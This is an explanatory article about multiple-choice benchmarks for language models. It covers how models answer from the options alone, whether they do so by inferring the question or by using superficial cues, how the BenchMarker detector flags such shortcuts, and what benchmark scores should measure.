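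To find out what the models were doing, Balepur and colleagues read their written reasoning. This is useful only if the reasoning bears some relation to how a model chose its answer, so they ran three checks:

- Models kept the same answer after adding reasoning far more often than chance would predict.
- GPT-5 could tell which option a model had chosen from its reasoning more than 90% of the time.
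- The researchers altered the options in 42 ARC questions, for example by duplicating the correct one or making it false. The three models they tested always changed their answer or mentioned the alteration.

The first two checks show that the reasoning is consistent with the answer, so a model that picked an option for a superficial reason and then invented a justification would pass both. The third is stronger, but it uses obvious alterations. A slight preference for longer or more hedged options might influence a model without appearing in its reasoning. Balepur and colleagues accept that they can't prove the reasoning is faithful and treat it as soft evidence.

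They sorted 180 pieces of reasoning about ARC questions by strategy.

| Strategy | Example from the models' reasoning |
|---|---|
| Recalling a fact | Living things need energy to survive, so that option is true |
| Rejecting a false option | Spiders eat insects, not grass |
| Noticing what options have in common | Three of them are non-renewable resources |
| Inferring the question | It probably asks for the best way to get reliable results |
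| Using a superficial cue | 1.5 is the "messiest" number |

Superficial cues appeared, but the other strategies were more common. When a model tried to infer the question and chose the correct option, the inferred question matched the real one 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it chose a wrong option, the match rates were 9% on ARC and 13% on MMLU.

This difference suggests that inferring the question helps a model choose the correct option, but choosing the correct option could also help it infer the question. A model that happens to pick correctly can work back from that option to the question, whereas a wrong option would point it to a different question. The models may also have seen some of the questions in training. None of the inferred questions was an exact copy, but a model can have memorized a question without reproducing it word for word.

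One ARC question shows more directly what a model relied on. It asks which object would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine, the correct answer, because it was the only object not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also correct, Gemini chose the bottle. The edit removed the cue but kept the option correct, so the original success was due to the cue.

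### BenchMarker's dividing line

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) turns the distinction into an automatic test. Three strong models answer from the options alone and then guess the question. BenchMarker reports a shortcut if their majority answer is correct but the guessed question does not match the real one. In the paper's example, the options are a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model that chose the can because it is the only drink would be using a shortcut, but a model that chose it after working out that the question is about recycling would not.

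A language model also judges whether two questions match. The best judge, GPT-5, agreed with human labels on 82% of 271 test items, compared with 64% for always answering "no shortcut". This accuracy is useful for surveying a benchmark but too low to settle individual cases.

The biggest change was for TruthfulQA, the test built on common falsehoods. Models could answer 83% of its questions from the options alone, but BenchMarker counted only 6% as having shortcuts.

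The 6% is hard to reconcile with Namjoo and colleagues' finding that negation helps separate TruthfulQA's true answers from its false ones. BenchMarker may miss this shortcut because the models choose an answer before they guess the question. If the options all concern what happens when someone breaks a mirror, a model could choose "nothing happens" because that option is negative, then still guess the question correctly.

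It can also report shortcuts that don't exist. If three models guess independently among four options, at least two will be right about 16% of the time, and a model that guesses correctly will seldom also produce the right question. Luck could largely explain BenchMarker's 12% shortcut rate for MMLU, but not its 31% rate for HellaSwag.

If shortcuts inflated ordinary scores, models that see the question should do better on items with shortcuts than on other items. Across the 12 benchmarks BenchMarker examined, ten models averaged 77% both on items with reported shortcuts and on the rest. SuperGPQA was an exception, with 53% on items with reported shortcuts and 47% on the rest. Removing the reported items did not change the ranking of the ten models, but neither did removing the same number of items at random, so the unchanged ranking is only weak reassurance.

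### What a multiple-choice score is for

Both papers cite Nikhil Chandak and his collaborators for the opposing view, that high accuracy without the question is evidence of a flawed benchmark. One can hold this view even if every success comes from inferring the question. Outside a test, people with a chemistry question rarely supply four options and guarantee that one is correct. If the options reveal the question, part of the score comes from help that ordinary users won't give, though a model may need considerable intelligence to use it. GPT-5's 55.7% on ARC without the question also leaves less than half of the scale to show what the question adds.

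The reply is that inferring the question requires the knowledge the test is about. A model has to know what people recycle to connect the soda can with recycling, whereas preferring the messiest number takes no science. A model that succeeds without the question may also still use it when it is given, as Srikanth and Rudinger found for premises in NLI. When Balepur and colleagues examined the reasoning for complete questions, the models never tried to guess the question, and superficial cues usually appeared only after the models had solved the problem.

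The dispute is about what the benchmark should measure, so even a perfect record of how the models reached their answers would not settle it. For TruthfulQA, both sides can accept that models answered 83% of the questions from the options and that most of their guesses at the question were right. Someone who wants to test whether models answer the question asked will worry about the 83%, while someone who wants to test knowledge and reasoning will worry about the 6%, or whatever the figure would be with a better detector.

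| What the model uses | Edit that tests it | Verdict if the target is knowledge and reasoning | Verdict if the target is answering the question asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One option is unlike the others | Make the options similar in kind | Spurious | Spurious |
| The options suggest a question | Keep the options and ask something else | Legitimate while the question is hidden | Spurious |

The second edit also shows where the two sides agree. Suppose the options are again the soda can, the plates, the motor oil and the medicine, but the question asks which one lubricates an engine. A model that sees this question should choose the motor oil. If it still chooses the can because the options suggest recycling, both sides consider it wrong.

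Researchers can change the format of a benchmark so that the model needs the question to answer correctly. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) pools the options from many questions and has the model match an answer to each question, which makes it hard to tell which options belonged together. Researchers can also delete some of the correct answers, allow "none" as a response, and count how often the model still picks an option for those questions. If the questions come with a passage, researchers can remove it and measure how much accuracy drops in each format. If the drop is small, most of the score came from the questions, the options or the model's memory.
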